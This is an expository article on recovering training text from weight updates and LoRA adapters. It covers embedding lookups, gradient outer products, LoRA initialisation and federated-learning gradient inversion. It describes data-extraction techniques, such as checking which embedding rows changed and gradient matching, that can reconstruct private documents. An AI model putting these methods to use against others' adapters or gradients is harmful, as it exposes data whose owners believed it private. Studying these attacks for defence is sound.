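# Recovering text from a weight update by projecting it onto token embeddings, and what adapters store

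## Weight updates, adapters and token embeddings

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model, usually on a much smaller body of text. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other to get the weight update, which depends on the fine-tuning text. Recovering text from a weight update means working backwards from the update to some or all of that text. One method uses token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word fragments in the model. Some directions in the update lie in the same space as these vectors, so one can check which tokens they point towards.

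The problem has become practical because people now distribute weight updates separately from the base model, as adapters, which are small sets of trained weights that load on top of the unchanged model. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters made from "skills", which are documents that tell a model how to handle a class of tasks. A user can read a skill before trusting it, but the adapter made from it is a block of numbers. A technique for reading adapters would help that user, but it would also help a stranger reconstruct a document whose owner thought releasing only the weights kept it private.

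How much text an adapter could store, how much it does store after a given training run, and how much a particular method can recover are three different quantities. A method's failure to recover text doesn't show that the adapter hasn't stored it.

### Tokens and their embeddings

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its token embedding, a vector that it learned in training. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives the usual sizes as 30,000 to 130,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 numbers in each vector. The embeddings form a matrix with one row per token, and the model looks up a token by taking its row.

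To get from its final vector to a token, the model uses the output embedding (many papers say "unembedding"), which also holds one vector per token. It takes the dot product of the final vector with each of these vectors, then converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

Some models use a single table for both input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, note that Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while those of 8 billion and above keep two tables. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, the average cosine similarity between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Fitting the best linear map from one table to the other raised it only to 0.574.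 The word that a direction points towards can therefore depend on which table is used. A tied table resembles an output table more than an input table. After the same kind of fitting, the tied OLMo-1B's table had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output table and 0.525 to its input table.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason not to expect the output table to undo the input table. With no layers in between, the two tables together can at best predict each next token from the current one, so "Barack" should lead to "Obama", not back to "Barack".

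### The residual stream and the matrices that act on it

The model's layers sit between the two tables. At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

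Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Its individual coordinates therefore have no meaning of their own. Interpreting a direction requires comparing it with other vectors in the same model, and token embeddings are the obvious choice because each one belongs to a known token.

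The linear maps are weight matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. Each number in y is the dot product of x with one row of W, so the rows determine which inputs the layer responds to. The vector y is also a weighted sum of the columns of W, so the columns determine which outputs the layer can produce. The row space is therefore the matrix's input side, and the column space is its output side.

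In models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, each layer has seven of these matrices. Four (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, which moves information between positions. The other three (gate, up and down) belong to the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices take the residual stream as input, after a normalisation step that rescales it, while the attention output and down matrices add to the stream. One can therefore compare token embeddings directly with the input side of an update to any of the first five matrices, and with the output side of an update to either of the other two. Swadha and colleagues count 252 matrices in the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, of which 72 write into the residual stream.

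### Weight updates and task vectors

The weight update of a matrix is its value after fine-tuning minus its value before:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{pre}}$$

A task vector is made by subtracting each pretrained weight matrix from its fine-tuned version and joining the differences into one long vector. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term, defined the vector as τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, where θ is all the weights, and showed that one can do arithmetic with it.

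Their clearest example is subtraction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer left the share at 4.8%, so the effect comes from the direction of the update. Task vectors can also be added. An image model with two of them added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. They used a third operation, analogy, to improve sentiment classification on Yelp reviews without Yelp labels. They took the task vector for sentiment on Amazon reviews and added the difference between the task vectors for plain language modelling on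 Yelp and on Amazon. This raised the accuracy of the language model T5-base from 92.3% to 93.0%, against 93.4% for training on labelled Yelp data, but the larger T5-large improved only from 95.0% to 95.1%.

Task arithmetic shows that a weight update holds information about its training data in a form that simple operations preserve, but it doesn't show which words the data contained. *Model Merging* (2026) proves that after a single epoch of gradient descent, the update, or task vector, equals the negative gradient times a constant. The gradient depends on the inputs that went through the model, so the update does too.

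Other papers use "task vector" to mean something else. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses it for a vector of activations that a model computes when its prompt contains worked examples of a task. No weights change, and the vector is lost when the computation ends unless someone saves it. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions both senses. Only the weight-space sense is relevant to reading weight updates.

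### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every number in the model. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid this. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training acts on two thin matrices whose product is the update:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{in}}}$$

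Here r is the rank, typically between 1 and a few hundred, and α is a scaling constant. ΔW has at most r independent input directions and r independent output directions, whatever the training data. The input directions lie in the span of the rows of A, and the output directions lie in the span of the columns of B.

Hu and colleagues start A with random Gaussian numbers and B with zeros, so ΔW is initially zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like its base. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes the common variant in the Hugging Face PEFT library, where A starts from a uniform distribution with scale 1/√d_in and B again starts from zero. The first training step changes only B, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor, which is still zero. According to Thinking Machines, the number of steps A needs to move far from its random start depends on the ratio between its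 initial scale and its learning rate. After a short training run, A, the input side of the adapter, can therefore still be largely random, which makes token embeddings harder to find there.

The two factors hold r(d_in + d_out) numbers, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) sets out, against d_in · d_out for the full matrix. For a rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices of Llama-3.1-8B the count goes like this:

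| Matrix | d_in | d_out | d_in + d_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |

At rank 8, the adapter has 81,920 × 8 = 655,360 parameters per layer, or 20,971,520 across the model's 32 layers. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of document-level adapters, reports the same total, about 0.26% of the base model's 8.0 billion parameters.

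Some adapters cover only a subset of the seven matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the MLP matrices learn markedly better, and that also adapting the attention matrices brings no further improvement.

The individual numbers in A and B are partly arbitrary, so the matrices are hard to interpret separately. For any invertible r × r matrix M, the factors BM and M⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so one update has infinitely many factorisations. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by converting each update to a canonical form, ending with a singular value decomposition. The decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of at most r terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. People who interpret adapters usually work with those directions. They can do the same after a developer has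 merged the adapter into the model, provided the base model is public, because subtracting W from the merged weights recovers the update.

### Three ways to make an adapter

The most familiar way to set A and B is gradient descent on text, which adjusts them to make the model more likely to predict each next token of the training text. *Mostly Reading* does this for 500 steps, with the loss covering the whole training string. Swadha and colleagues train an extreme version, the "recitation" adapter, to print one document word for word after a trigger.

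Context distillation never asks the model to reproduce the document. The same model plays two parts, a teacher with the document c in its prompt and a student without it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where x is a question, y an answer, and KL a measure of how far the student's distribution over answers is from the teacher's. In practice one generates many questions, samples the teacher's answers, and trains the student on the pairs. Swadha and colleagues used about 240 requests per skill and call the results "behavioural" adapters. An answer may happen to repeat a phrase from the document, but the document itself is never the target.

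Both methods need a training run for every document, but a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, needs only one for all of them. Charakorn and colleagues pass a document through the frozen base model and feed the activations at each layer to a hypernetwork of 309 million parameters, which returns the rows of A and the columns of B. They train it across many documents on the distillation objective above. Processing a new document then takes one forward pass, and Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* reports that this takes under a second. To test retrieval, they hid a four-digit number in filler text and asked an adapted Gemma model for the number without including that text in the prompt. Retrieval stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what fits in the model's prompt.

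How an adapter was made matters for recovering text from it. An adapter from a recitation run was trained with its document's exact tokens as targets. A hypernetwork makes an adapter for a document without that document ever entering a training loss, so the adapter contains whatever the hypernetwork learned to write for documents of that kind. Swadha and colleagues use two versions of one hypernetwork, the first trained to make adapters that store their document and the second trained further for behaviour on tasks. An argument about what gradients must contain applies to the first two methods but has little bearing on hypernetworks.

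### Finding the nearest token

Given a direction v from an update, a lookup scores every token embedding e against it and keeps the highest. There are two usual scores:

$$v \cdot e = \|v\|\,\|e\|\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{v \cdot e}{\|v\|\,\|e\|}$$

The dot product scales with the length of an embedding, while cosine similarity depends only on its direction. For output embeddings, the dot product has a natural meaning because the model computes its logits that way. But Lopardo and colleagues found that the length of output embeddings in OLMo-1B varies with token frequency, rising up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falling. A ranking by dot product can therefore favour certain tokens for reasons unrelated to v. At the early checkpoint they plotted, the input embeddings of the same untied model had nearly equal lengths, so the two scores would rank them similarly.

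Lookup works as well as it does because most embeddings are nearly perpendicular to each other. Guha measured the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings in dozens of models. In many of the larger models, the similarities cluster tightly around zero, with a tail of related pairs. The nearest neighbours of "cat" are forms like "Cat" and "cats", so even an exact match also returns related tokens. Mixtures of embeddings are harder to look up. For the textbook sum "king" − "man" + "woman", Guha found "queen" among the top 40 tokens but not first, even after removing every token that contained "king" or "woman". A second group of models, nearly all with tied embeddings, has average similarities well above zero, so a high cosine similarity is much weaker evidence of a match in those models.

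A lookup also always returns a real word, even for pure noise. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given token. The best match among 128,000 tokens should still have a cosine near 0.07.

### Four grades of recovery

"Recovering the text" can mean recovering any of four things, ordered here from least to most complete. The first is the subject of the document the adapter comes from, such as code review. The second is the document's content words, the particular terms it uses, in no order. The third is its instructions or facts, regardless of wording, and the fourth is the exact text in order.

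These grades differ greatly in how much information they require. Swadha and colleagues calculate that identifying one of their 11,000 training skills takes about 13.4 bits. Without an adapter, their writer model needs roughly 2.5 bits per token to encode a skill document, so 1,000 tokens of exact text take about 2,500 bits, nearly two hundred times as much. Storage capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small model, and at that rate the 21-million-parameter adapter above could store more than 40 million bits.

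Recovering a document's content words is not enough to recover its instructions, because their meaning also depends heavily on word order and negation. For example, "run the tests before you commit" and "commit before you run the tests" contain the same words. To score instructions, Swadha and colleagues draw up a fixed checklist from the original document and have a judge model mark each item in the recovered one. A full match scores 1 and a partial match ½, and coverage is the average score. The verdicts depend partly on the judge, and two judge models agreed on only 272 of 485. Exact text can be checked without a judge. One of their examples, a programming skill recovered at 68% coverage, shows the difference between recovering instructions and recovering exact text. The structure and most of the code survived, but the recovered version calls a function `createStore` where the original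 has `create`, and it is missing one method.

A lower grade can also be mistaken for a higher one. Someone who knows only that an adapter concerns code review can write sensible advice on code review, and some of it will match the original text. Swadha and colleagues measured this by using each adapter only to find the most similar document in their training collection, then submitting that document as the answer. The retrieved documents covered 26.9% of the originals' key instructions, or 15.3% when skills with near-copies in the collection were excluded.

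## Why a weight update contains traces of its inputs

Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding up one small matrix for every position in the training text. Each is the product of two vectors: the input that reached the layer at that position and an error signal that depends on what the model should have predicted. The two vectors contain traces of different parts of the text.

### One gradient step

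A weight matrix W turns an input x into y = Wx. The loss L is the number that training is meant to reduce. The error signal δ is the gradient of L with respect to y. Each entry of δ is the rate at which L would rise if the corresponding entry of y rose slightly.

Now consider a single weight W_ab, in row a and column b. It affects only y_a, where it multiplies x_b. Raising the weight by a small ε therefore raises y_a by εx_b, and raises the loss by εδ_a x_b. The derivative is δ_a x_b, and collecting the derivatives for all the weights gives an outer product:

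$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^\top$$

*ResRL* (2026) gives this entry-by-entry proof for a model's output layer. *GradOrth* (2023) points out that the relation holds for any fully connected layer, including in networks with nonlinear units, because only the error calculation changes.

Every position in a text passes through the same W, so the contributions add. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then makes the update

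$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top$$

Each row of ΔW is a weighted sum of the inputs x_i, and each column is a weighted sum of the error signals δ_i. With n token positions, the rank of ΔW is at most n. For a 20-token prompt, the 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 × 4,096 update therefore come from 20 pairs of vectors.

Applying the update to some new input x′ gives

$$\Delta W x' = -\eta \sum_i (x_i \cdot x')\,\delta_i$$

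The change in the layer's output is a sum of the old error signals with their signs reversed, each weighted by how similar the new input is to the old input paired with that signal.

These inputs are token embeddings only at the bottom of the model. The query, key and value matrices of the first layer receive the normalised embedding (with a position vector added first in models like GPT-2). The other matrices that read from the residual stream receive the embedding after earlier parts of the model have added to it. The attention output and down matrices receive internal activations, which don't lie in the embedding space. The contributions also differ in size, since a position with a tiny error signal adds almost nothing to the update. The formula describes one step of plain gradient descent, while a finished adapter comes from hundreds of steps, usually with an optimiser that distorts the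 gradient.

### The exact case: the input embedding matrix

Looking up an embedding is also a matrix multiplication. Write token number k as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying it by the embedding matrix picks out row k. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) derives both the forward and the backward pass of an embedding layer this way. A one-hot input makes the outer product very sparse: the error signal goes into one row and every other row gets zero. Quigley (2026), in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, proves the general version, in which row k of the gradient is

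$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_k} = \sum_{t\,:\,i_t = k} g_t$$

Here i_t is the token at position t and g_t is the error signal at the output of the lookup. If token k never occurred, the sum is empty and the row is exactly zero, so we can list the tokens in the text by checking which rows changed. This check doesn't depend on similarity, because one-hot vectors are all perpendicular to each other.

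The nonzero rows of the embedding gradient identify the input tokens only if the model keeps separate input and output tables. In a tied model, the output layer's gradient lands on the same rows, and since the model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, almost every row changes. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. For the untied Pythia-160M, the nonzero rows in the combined gradient of 128 movie-review sentences identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives. For GPT-2, which ties its tables, they had to start from the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients. Those rows included 875 of the 906 tokens, but only 21% of them were correct. They also note that the last token of a sentence is predicted but never used as input, so that occurrence gives its row no input gradient.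 This may account for some of the 55 tokens they missed in Pythia.

Most adapters leave the embedding matrix frozen, so they don't allow this exact reading. The matrices they do change receive overlapping inputs.

### Three tokens, two of which occurred

A small example shows what overlap does. Suppose a model has three-dimensional embeddings, and a layer that maps them to two numbers:

| Token | Embedding | Occurred? | Error signal |
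|---|---|---|---|
| tax | (1, 0, 0) | Yes | (2, −1) |
| river | (0, 1, 0) | Yes | (1, 1) |
| lamp | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | No | |

The update after one step is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\left[\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}(1,0,0) + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}(0,1,0)\right] = -\eta\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular value decomposition of this matrix has two terms, with strengths of about 2.30η and 1.30η. The input direction of the stronger one is about (0.96, 0.29, 0), which is mostly "tax" because "tax" had the larger error. The table gives the cosine of each token with the two directions, ignoring signs, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary:

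| Token | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| tax | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| river | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| lamp | 0.57 | 0.17 |

A lookup on the first direction alone ranks "lamp" above "river", even though only "river" appeared in the input. "Lamp" scores well only because its embedding is similar to that of "tax". A lookup on the second direction recovers "river".

Measuring how much the layer's output changes for each token doesn't solve the problem. By the formula for ΔWx′, the output for "lamp" changes 0.6 times as much as the output for "tax". The change for "lamp" has length 1.34η, compared with 1.41η for "river".

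The span test does better. The two inputs span the plane where the third coordinate is zero. "Tax" and "river" lie in that plane, but "lamp" has a component of 0.8 outside it, so the test rejects it. The test can still give a false positive, since a fourth token at (0.6, 0.8, 0) would pass without having occurred. With 20 inputs in 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated embedding is very unlikely to lie in the span, which is why attacks on single gradients use this test. It loses its power as the number of independent inputs approaches the number of dimensions. This has already happened on the output side of the example, where two independent error signals fill a two-dimensional space and every vector would pass.

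### Error signals point towards the next token

The output side needs its own derivation. Let h be the model's final vector, u_k the output embedding of token k, and p_k the probability that the model gives that token. If the correct next token is t, the error signal on the logits is p_k for every wrong token and p_t − 1 for the correct one. Passing this back through the output embeddings gives the error signal on h:

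$$\delta = \sum_k p_k u_k - u_t$$

This leaves out the final normalisation. The first term is the average output embedding of the tokens the model predicted, and the second, u_t, is the embedding of the token that came next. Gradient descent subtracts δ, so it moves the output towards u_t and away from that average.

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, that token's coefficient is −0.9, and the other tokens' coefficients are positive and add up to 0.9. If it gave the correct token a probability of 0.99, the coefficient is only −0.01. The less probable the model considered the correct token, therefore, the stronger the trace that token leaves on the output side.

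The residual stream passes this vector back to earlier layers unchanged, alongside whatever comes back through the layers in between. It is therefore part of the error signal at every matrix that writes to the stream. What one can read from a matrix depends on its place in the model:

| Matrix | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | One-hot token identities | Error signals in the residual stream |
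| Query, key, value, gate, up | Normalised residual stream | Errors in an internal space with no token embeddings |
| Attention output, down | Internal activations | Error signals in the residual stream, pointing towards targets |
| Output embedding | Final hidden states | One error per vocabulary token |

The last row of the table covers the output embedding. Shrikanth and colleagues prove that the negative gradient for a token's output embedding is the sum of the hidden states just before each occurrence of that token, minus a background term over all positions. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives the same product of hidden states and prediction errors for a one-layer model. Each row of an update to the output embedding therefore corresponds to a target token and contains information about the contexts that preceded it.

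### Backward Lens

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) tested this account on several sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama2-7B, using 100 prompts sampled from CounterFact, a dataset for editing facts in language models. For each prompt, they ran a single backward pass to push the model toward a new answer, such as "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". They used plain gradient descent on one prompt at a time and computed the loss only on the answer.

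In every MLP layer but the last, the measured rank of the gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time. Repeating a word doesn't lower the rank, because position information makes the two inputs differ. In the last layer the rank was 1, because the loss covers only one prediction and no later attention layer can carry information to it from the other positions. Training on every next token would remove this exception.

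"Backward Lens" calls the way the MLP learns "imprint and shift". An MLP in GPT-2 has two matrices, one that reads from the residual stream into a set of hidden units and one that writes back. The imprint is the change to the first matrix, where the row for hidden unit j changes by −ηδ_j x, a positive or negative multiple of the input. When the same input arrives again, the unit's value before its activation function changes by −ηδ_j‖x‖². The shift comes from the second matrix, where the column for unit j changes by −ηa_j δ, and a_j is the unit's activation. With the same activations again, that unit's contribution to the output changes by −ηa_j²δ. Because a_j² is never negative, every active unit moves the output against the error and therefore towards the target.

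Katz and colleagues used the logit lens to see which tokens these vectors correspond to. It scores a vector from inside the model against the output embeddings as if it were the final vector. For the second matrix, they looked at the lowest-ranked tokens because gradient descent subtracts the error signal. In the Messi example on GPT-2 medium, "Paris" dominated the error signals in most layers. In another edit to "Paris", related words like "Macron" also appeared. Across the 100 prompts, the target was among the least probable tokens for the last position's error signal in most layers of every model, though the results were weaker in the first few layers.

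The pattern was slightly less clear in Llama2-7B. In an edit that changed the completion of "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC", "BBC" ranked third from the bottom at the last position, and an empty token ranked last. "Apple" was often the most probable token, which also fits the formula, because a word the model expected has a positive coefficient and the update moves away from it.

The imprint is harder to read as text. At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the input at "Messi" was closest to the output embeddings of "Jr", "Junior" and "Sr", the input at "plays" to those of "football" and "golf", and the input at "for" to that of "Team". These are possible continuations, not the words at those positions. By the middle of the network, the residual stream already contains a developing prediction, and the output embeddings match that. So although the first matrix stores a copy of its input,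 looking up the tokens closest to that copy can return words that were never in the text.

Some positions also contributed much more than others. In the same layer, the error signals at "Messi" and "for" each had a length of 0.165, while those at the other four tokens were between 0.026 and 0.067. In GPT-2 XL, most of the change came from the subject's tokens in early layers and from the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Most other positions had almost no effect on the weights.

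Katz and colleagues then checked the shift by building an update without a backward pass. They took the last position's input to the second matrix of one MLP layer in GPT-2 XL, multiplied it by the output embedding of the new answer, and added the result to the matrix. On 1,000 CounterFact edits, this produced the new answer 99.4% of the time, matching ROME, an established editing method. On paraphrases of the prompt it reached only 41.6%, against 71.9% for ROME, and it did more damage to answers about related subjects. Still, one input and one target embedding were enough to make the edit, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the token lists alone.

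The derivation and the study both cover only one step on one prompt. The derivation also ignores normalisation, and the study leaves out the attention matrices. They show what a gradient contains, but they do not show whether the same tokens can still be recovered after a full fine-tuning run.

### When targets are also inputs

In the Messi edit, "Paris" was a target and did not appear in the prompt, so reading "Paris" from the output side does not show that the prompt mentioned it.

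Mistaking a target for an input is usually harmless with ordinary running text. Given a text of n tokens, the model receives tokens 1 to n−1 as inputs and learns to predict tokens 2 to n. The two lists differ only in that the first token is never a target and the last is never an input. So if an adapter was trained to predict every next token of a document, a word correctly read from its output side was almost certainly an input too. The update alone doesn't support this inference, which depends on knowing how the adapter was trained.

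In other kinds of training, the inputs and targets differ. Developers who fine-tune on questions and answers often compute the loss only on the answers, so the questions are inputs but never targets. The questions can still leave traces on the input side of the update, because attention carries error signals back to their positions, but the output side points towards words in the answers.

In context distillation, the student never receives the document as input or as a target. If the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities directly, the error signal on the logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. The output side of the update then points towards tokens that the document made more likely, and the input side contains the questions and the answers so far. If the student trains on sampled answers instead, the targets are the tokens in those answers. In both cases,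 the document affects the update only through the teacher's outputs.

### What changes with LoRA

A LoRA adapter adds s·B(Ax) to Wx, where s = α/r. Applying the outer-product rule twice gives the gradients of A and B. For B, the input is Ax and the error signal is sδ. For A, the input is x and the error signal is what comes back through B, which is sB^⊤δ. Writing G for the full gradient Σδ_i x_i^⊤,

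$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s\sum_i \delta_i (Ax_i)^\top = s\,GA^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\sum_i (B^\top\delta_i)\,x_i^\top = s\,B^\top G$$

*AltLoRA* (2025) describes this as an implicit compression of the full gradient into low-rank spaces. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, evaluate these at the usual start, where B is zero: A's gradient vanishes and B's is sGA^⊤. The first step therefore depends on each input x only through Ax, which is r numbers in place of the original 4,096 or so. The resulting update is

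$$\Delta W = -\eta s^2 \sum_i \delta_i \left(A_0^\top A_0 x_i\right)^\top$$

where A_0 is the random starting value. Compared with full fine-tuning, the vector A_0^⊤A_0x has taken the place of the input x. It always lies in the span of A_0's rows, whatever the text was.

In the three-token example, suppose a rank-1 adapter has A_0 = (0, 0.6, 0.8). A_0x is 0.6 for "river" but 0 for "tax", so "tax" leaves no trace in the update even though it has the largest error. The input side of the update is A_0 itself, and a lookup on it gives 0.64 for "lamp", 0.6 for "river" and 0 for "tax".

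Zhang and colleagues calculate that for the usual uniform starting distribution, the average of A_0^⊤A_0 over many random starts is the identity matrix times r/(3d_in), so on average the distorted input points in the same direction as x. But a single adapter has only one random start, for which the cosine between x and A_0^⊤A_0x is typically about √(r/d_in). At rank 8 and 4,096 dimensions this is 0.044, below the roughly 0.07 that the best-matching wrong token reaches by chance. A simple lookup would therefore usually miss the true token, even if the adapter had trained for one step on a single word. The rank would have to exceed about 20 for the true token to typically score above 0.07.

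Someone with the adapter file has both A and B, and can do better by computing Ae for every candidate embedding e and comparing the results with B. But this comparison takes place in only r dimensions. For a rank-8 adapter, eight independent inputs are enough to fill that space, and a span test then accepts every candidate.

From the second step on, B is no longer zero and A begins to move. Its gradient is a weighted sum of inputs, so under plain gradient descent

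$$A_t = A_0 + (\text{rows in the span of the inputs})$$

The training text does affect A, but a published adapter normally contains only the sum of A's random starting value, A_0, and the change made by training. Someone who knew A_0, for example from the random seed, could subtract it and apply the span test to the difference.

How much A changes during training is disputed, or at least easy to overstate. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) proves that after T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the update equals the frozen-A formula, summed over the steps, plus a term of order η³. This is because B is of order η, so the change in A is of order η² and its effect on their product is of order η³. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) relies on the same kind of bound and concludes that A acts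 more as a random perturbation than as a store of knowledge.

That conclusion seems too strong for ordinary fine-tuning. The bound applies to small learning rates with the number of steps held fixed, so it doesn't show that A stays near its starting value over a long run. Most people also train adapters with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step to roughly the learning rate even when the gradient is small, so A can move about as fast as B from the second step. The argument also depends on B starting at zero, but *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) starts both factors at nonzero values based on singular directions, so both shape the update from the first step.

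The output side doesn't have this problem because B starts at zero, so under plain gradient descent its columns contain only weighted sums of error signals. In a briefly trained adapter, the output sides of the attention output and down matrices should therefore be easier to read than any input side, and they point towards the targets.

The gradient is also spread very unevenly over the model. Zhang and colleagues estimated the initial LoRA gradient for all 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B and found that the down matrix in layer 6 accounted for 14.7–18.2% of the total squared size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the peak was the down matrix in layer 1. These matrices write to the residual stream, so they are candidates for a lookup of targets. But they are in early layers, where the logit lens worked less well for Katz and colleagues, and a large gradient isn't necessarily informative. The same matrix had the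 largest gradient across four quite different training sets, which means much of that gradient's size must come from the base model.

### Updates computed from a prompt

An update can also carry text into a model's weights without any gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, ask what change to the weights would have the same effect as putting a context in the prompt. Let a be the output of an attention layer at the current token without the context, let a_C be the output with it, and let W be the first MLP matrix after the attention layer. The goal is a ΔW for which (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C. The smallest matrix that achieves this is

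$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying the update by a gives W(a_C − a), exactly the missing part. The update is a single outer product, like a gradient from one position. Its input side is a, which comes from the current token and contains nothing from the removed context. The context appears only on the output side, in a_C − a.

In a simplified attention layer without softmax, that difference is a sum of the context tokens' value vectors, each weighted by how well its key matches the current token's query. The update then multiplies this sum by W. To look for a context token in the output side, one would have to pass the token's embedding through the same matrices before comparing the two, because the output side lies in the MLP's internal space.

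The formula holds exactly for a simple block, but models with residual connections also need an added vector. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with the context and with the modified weights agreed to about one part in a million. On the same kind of task, these updates pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the examples in the context. However, ΔW depends on the current token, so each new token needs a new update.

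Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, combine many of these into one fixed update. They run the model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, and choose the matrix that best reproduces the differences by least squares:

$$\Delta W = \left(\sum_i W(a_{C,i} - a_i)\,a_i^\top\right)\left(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The columns are still sums of the instruction's effects, and the rows sums of activations from the example inputs. The method was tested on Gemma 3 1B, with an added vector computed from the same differences. For instructions to add or multiply numbers, ten examples were enough for the modified model to score 100% without the instruction. When rewriting toxic comments, it reduced toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as with the instruction in the prompt (6.7%). The method worked much less well for recalling capital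 cities, where the modified model scored 47.6%, compared with 79.0% with the instruction in the prompt.

They also used the method to store new facts, in this case small made-up dictionaries. Accuracy was 100% for up to four entries and 91% for 32, but dropped significantly when they phrased the questions differently from the examples used to make the update. This may be because, by the formula for ΔWx′, the matrix responds to a new input only as far as that input resembles the a_i, which came from questions with one particular wording. A lookup on the input side of such an update would search the example questions rather than the dictionary, which entered through the output side.

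## Recovering text from a single gradient

Text is easiest to recover from an update made by one training step on a small batch. Published adapters aren't updates of this kind, but federated learning produces them routinely. It lets clients such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client computes a gradient on its own text and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients it receives and updates the model. The server also has the model's weights, so it can attempt gradient inversion, which means working out what text would have produced a given gradient.

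Most studies assume that the server follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. A server that tampers with the model before sending it out is a much stronger attacker.

### Adjusting a guess until its gradient matches

People long assumed that gradients were safe to share. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that they aren't, recovering images to the pixel and texts to the token. Attacks of this kind start from random dummy inputs x′, compute the gradient those inputs would cause, and adjust them to bring it closer to the real gradient g:

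$$\min_{x'}\ \|\nabla_W L(x') - g\|^2$$

Gradient matching works better for images than for text. Pixel values can change gradually, but tokens are discrete, so the optimiser has to search the continuous embedding space and may stop at a vector that isn't close to any token. TAG (2021) applied gradient matching to transformer language models. LAMP (2022) alternated gradient matching with discrete changes to the text and used a language model to favour fluent sentences.

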